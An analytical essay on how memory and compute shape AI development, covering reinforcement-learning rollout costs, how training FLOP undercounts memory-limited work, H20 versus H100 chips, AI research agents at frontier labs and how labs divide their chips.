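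Distillation can make a model look unusually efficient, whether judged by parameter count or training FLOP. A small model that learns from a larger one's answers benefits from the larger model's parameters and training, but its own totals include neither. If the larger model belongs to another company, outsiders may not know it was used.

A model with more parameters can take up less memory if its parameters are stored in fewer bits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has over 50% more parameters than Kimi K2, but with its experts at 4 bits, it takes up less memory than Kimi K2 does at 8 bits.

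A model can also look up facts it doesn't store, and most operators now give their models search tools. When Sugiura and colleagues gave the models a terminal and web access, the gap between the best open-weight model and Fable 5 shrank from 12 points to about 4. The ranking changed little, so knowledge stored in the weights still helped, but less than before.

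## Does frontier development itself run on memory?

Memory could affect what a model can do through its stored parameters, and also earlier, while a developer is still making the model. Reinforcement learning, the stage that produces reasoning models, requires running the model during training because the model has to write the text it learns from. Leicht describes the H20 as a chip for deployment and not development, which assumes that training a model and running it are separate jobs. That assumption mostly holds for pre-training but not for reinforcement learning.

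### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeats the same cycle hundreds or thousands of times. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each step into three phases:

1. The model writes attempts at a batch of problems. These attempts are called rollouts.
2. A program or a second model scores the attempts.
3. The developer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely, and the next step starts from the new weights.

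The first phase generates the rollouts by ordinary decode, with a KV cache for each one. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies HBM bandwidth as the main limit on rollouts, as it is in most serving systems. Scoring is quick, since a second model only reads the finished text. The update can process all the tokens in parallel, as in pre-training, because the text is already complete.

A typical step for a model with 32 billion parameters uses a large batch of about 8,000 rollouts. *SortedRL* reports that a leading reasoning model of that size takes 15 to 20 minutes to generate the rollouts for one step.

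On the eight-H200 server running DeepSeek-V3, generating rollouts takes longer than the update that trains on them, even though it needs less arithmetic. The server has room for 215 rollouts of 30,000 tokens each, or about 6.5 million tokens. If all the rollouts start together, their caches grow from nothing to 453 gigabytes, so each pass reads about 900 gigabytes on average and takes 23 milliseconds. The 30,000 passes take just under 12 minutes. The update needs 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, three times as many as generation, but takes less time at 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

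| Phase | FLOP | Time | Share of FLOP | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 11.7 minutes | 25% | 61% |
| Updating weights | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7.5 minutes | 75% | 39% |

These times exclude network delays, scoring and the arithmetic in attention. Eight chips couldn't hold V3's training state, so the second row describes eight chips' share of a larger cluster. While generating, the server uses about 4% of its peak 8-bit arithmetic speed.

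### Measured time spent on rollouts

In most measurements of real training systems, generation takes an even larger share, and output length explains much of the variation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that went through two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, generation took 23% of the time and updating the weights took 41%. In the second, generation took 87% of the time because the rollouts were longer, averaging about 3,700 tokens with a limit of 16,384.

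Other systems show the same pattern. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model with outputs of up to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. At the low end, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least half for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%, and attributes its own lower figure to shorter responses.

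Chips spend some of that time waiting. In one step that *EfficientRollout* (2026) examines, 99% of a Llama model's rollouts finished within 30 seconds, but the last took 123 seconds. Most of the chips had little to do for the last three quarters of the phase, while the final 1% of rollouts finished. *History Rhymes* likewise found that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. Better scheduling could recover much of this time without extra memory.

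An experiment with speculative decoding gives more direct evidence that memory is the bottleneck while the chips are busy. In speculative decoding, a method that takes little compute guesses the next few tokens and the model checks them all in one pass, so the chip does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights. If arithmetic were the limit, the extra checking would slow generation. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) instead found that generation ran 1.5 times as fast in one setup and 1.8 times as fast in another, with no visible effect on how well the model learned. Generation had taken 65–72% of each training step, so the whole step ran only 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast.

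So reinforcement learning depends on memory, much as serving does, but a developer with less memory can generate the same rollouts in several rounds. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* found that generation time was roughly proportional to the number of rollouts once the batch was large enough. Memory therefore affects how quickly a developer can do a given amount of reinforcement learning more than it affects how much the model can learn from it.

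### What training FLOP leaves out

Because generation does so little arithmetic per second, training FLOP gives an hour of it much less weight than an hour of pre-training. Suppose generation takes a share g of the time, and updates run as fast as pre-training. Generation adds a third to the update's arithmetic, so the total is four thirds of it. Compared with pre-training on the same chips, an hour of reinforcement learning then adds

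$$\frac{\text{FLOP per hour of reinforcement learning}}{\text{FLOP per hour of pre-training}} = \frac{4}{3}(1 - g)$$

This comes to 40% when generation takes 70% of the time, 13% when it takes 90%, and 7% when it takes 95%. If a developer spent half a year on pre-training and half a year on reinforcement learning with a g of 90%, pre-training would make up 88% of its reported FLOP. An outsider who estimated FLOP by multiplying chips, time and a typical pre-training utilization would overstate the second half-year's FLOP by a factor of 7.5.

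Training that uses relatively little compute can still improve a model a lot. Epoch AI, in a post written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. Reasoning training raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 48% to 77%, and Epoch AI's best guess is that it used less than a tenth of the compute of pre-training. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the score. Part of the gain came from o1 reasoning for longer when it answered, so training compute doesn't account for all of it.

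The compute total also depends on whether discarded rollouts are counted. The Commission counts discarded synthetic examples, and the same logic would cover discarded rollouts. If a developer generates ten rollouts and trains on one, generating them takes 20 FLOP per parameter for every token it trains on, and the update takes 6. The total is 26 if all ten rollouts are counted and 8 if only the one used for training is.

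Other counts leave much of this out. Epoch AI notes that the revoked US executive order did not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, and that its own estimates don't either. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU's approach is therefore more complete, but because it counts only arithmetic, a developer's months of memory-limited work add little to the total.

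### The growing share of reinforcement learning

In 2024, Heim and Koessler treated everything after pre-training as roughly 1% of total training compute. But Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model, V3. Scher and colleagues' estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the related R1 is consistent with this, since it is about a fifth more than V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. During 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 10% to 71%.

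In July 2025, xAI showed a chart for Grok 4 in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. If the chart measured chip time, and generation took 70% of the time spent on reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would have used only 40% as many FLOP as pre-training.

Epoch AI put the growth of reasoning training compute at about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and expected it could soon make up most of training compute. When reasoning training grows from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase would make the total 5.5 times as large, so that growth rate can't last long past that point.

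Developers also differ in how they divide compute between pre-training and post-training. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training, well below the share in the Grok 4 chart. A small team that starts from someone else's model can spend most of its own GPU-hours on reinforcement learning. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours and all the team's other training took 327, though the 327 excludes the pre-training of the models the team started from.

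### Ord's argument about inference during training

If a model performs better when it thinks longer, a developer can use the long thinking to train a better model instead of to serve customers. In the Forethought essay, Ord considers two ways to do this. In the simpler one, a reasoning model writes large numbers of proofs, programs or essays, and the developer keeps the best ones as training text for the next model. This would help if pre-training had slowed because good text was running out.

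The other way could have much larger effects. It follows the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero had a neural network that could suggest moves without looking ahead. A search procedure called the network thousands of times to look several moves ahead, which produced better play than the network alone but took much longer. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose. The improved network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from, and DeepMind repeated the cycle many times.

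After 40 days and 29 million games, the network had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had built some of the benefit of search into the network itself, so it played better even when it didn't search. Most of its final strength still depended on search, which added more than 2,100 points.

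Ord suggests that developers might do the same with language models, using reasoning in place of search. If that works, the hardware that runs models can also improve them, and it is too narrow to treat memory as a measure of deployment alone. Ord is unsure that it would work, because progress might stop early, or each round might need a larger network to learn the results of the previous round, which would increase the memory needed for weights. Many tasks people give language models also lack a test as clear as who won a game of Go.

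This kind of inference would count toward the EU's compute threshold, but Ord says the threshold requires oversight only when a company deploys the model. He is concerned that a company could therefore greatly improve its best model internally before outsiders learned of it.

### How useful H20s are for training

The H20 has plenty of memory but little arithmetic capacity, so it is a good test of whether such chips are useful only for deployment. With the dense 70-billion-parameter model and conversations 30,000 tokens long, an H20 generates tokens about 1.2 times as fast as an H100, but it does arithmetic at only 15% of the H100's speed. The time it needs for one step of reinforcement learning therefore depends on how much of the step is spent generating tokens and how much is spent updating the model.

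| Share of the step an H100 spends generating | H20's time relative to H100's |
|---|---|
| None (as in pre-training) | 6.7 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 70% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 1.4 |
| 95% | 1.1 |

The H20 is therefore nearly as fast as the H100 at reinforcement learning with very long rollouts, at least on this model, even though it takes almost seven times as long at pre-training. It loses most of that advantage with DeepSeek's models. If it generates tokens at a quarter of the H100's speed, as LMSYS's measurements suggest, its slowdown in the 90% row rises from 1.4 to 4.3.

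A developer with both chips could give each the work that suits it. Suppose 1,000 H100s spend 90% of their time generating rollouts for the dense model. About 750 H20s could take over the generation, freeing 900 H100s for pre-training or other arithmetic-heavy work. This estimate ignores the time needed to send new weights to the H20s after every step.

Some evidence suggests that developers have trained large models on hardware of this kind. The Institute for Progress reported in April 2025 that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility where it had trained a large model, but this doesn't establish that Tencent used the H20s for the training. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, said in 2025 that it could pre-train a mixture-of-experts model with 290 billion parameters on lower-specification chips, which it didn't name, for about 20% less than it would cost on high-end chips.

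Pre-training on H20s is possible but slow. Even a developer with faster chips has a reason to want H20s for reinforcement learning.

### AI agents as researchers

Developers also use models to do research. An agent that writes training code or looks for a bug generates tokens from a long context, so it has the same memory needs as any other agent. The 6ND count for the model it helps build doesn't include the agent's compute.

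OpenAI's researchers now use such agents heavily. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that until June, agents in its research organization ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at public prices. In October the median reached $2,400 and runtime averaged 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's November follow-up. The rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

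The agents also succeeded more often. The share of tasks they finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers had changed which tasks they handed over, so better delegation may explain part of the rise. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had helped produce important pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

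The best outside evidence on whether this makes models improve faster comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

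If that is right, training FLOP did not capture the main cause of the acceleration, and running models was an important part of it. But the estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

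Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

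Research labor includes both people and AI agents. Suppose progress became 1.9 times as fast. If R&D compute stayed the same, this would require 3.2 times as much research labor. If R&D compute doubled, it would require only 1.8 times as much, and compute would account for almost half of the acceleration. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share is below 50%.

METR's point about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can spend much more on experiments than on training the models it releases. In Tadepalli's model, the gain from memory for agents alone is also limited, because ten times as much research labor with the same compute for experiments gives only about 3.5 times the progress. Many of those experiments are training runs, which need arithmetic.

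The agents may not need much memory yet. In a laboratory of 1,000 researchers, each using a total of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time a day, an average of about 1,900 agents would be running at any moment. If each agent used V3 and had a history of 100,000 tokens, their caches would take up 13 terabytes. That would fit in the memory left after loading the weights on about 30 eight-H200 servers, whose 240 chips are 2.4% of the 10,000-chip company's total. OpenAI's models may need several times as much memory per agent, and usage peaks during the day, but the share would probably still be small.

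Someone tracking the company's total memory would therefore hardly notice the agents, even if the agents were nearly doubling its rate of progress. That could change quickly, since five more monthly doublings would bring the same laboratory to more than 7,000 chips.

### How laboratories divide their chips

Few public figures show how AI companies split their computing between development and customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with around $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. If OpenAI's chips were split in the same proportion, assuming that all of its memory served customers would have overestimated its deployment by a factor of 3.5. Both kinds of spending have grown a great deal since, so the current ratio could be quite different.

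Ord's essay says that deploying a commercial frontier system usually uses more compute than training it. This appears to contradict the figures for OpenAI's research spending, but those also include experiments and models it hadn't released, which Epoch AI thinks took most of the $5 billion.

The division can also change within days. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Given these percentages, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in those workloads. The total hardly changed, so an outsider counting chips or gigabytes would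 have missed the shift.

All of that movement was within research, but moving chips between research and serving customers needn't be harder when both jobs are decode. A server generating rollouts and a server handling customer requests can hold the same weights, fill the rest of their memory with the same kind of caches and leave most of their arithmetic units idle. Knowing how busy those units were would help an outsider recognize pre-training, which uses them much more heavily, but wouldn't reliably distinguish rollouts or research agents from customer traffic.

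The clearest differences are in what the developer does with the output. Rollouts are used to update the model's weights every few minutes, research agents' work goes into the company's own code and experiments, and customers' answers go outside the company. The developer knows which output is which. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how a frontier developer allocates its compute, and reports the company's own allocation as one of three measurements.
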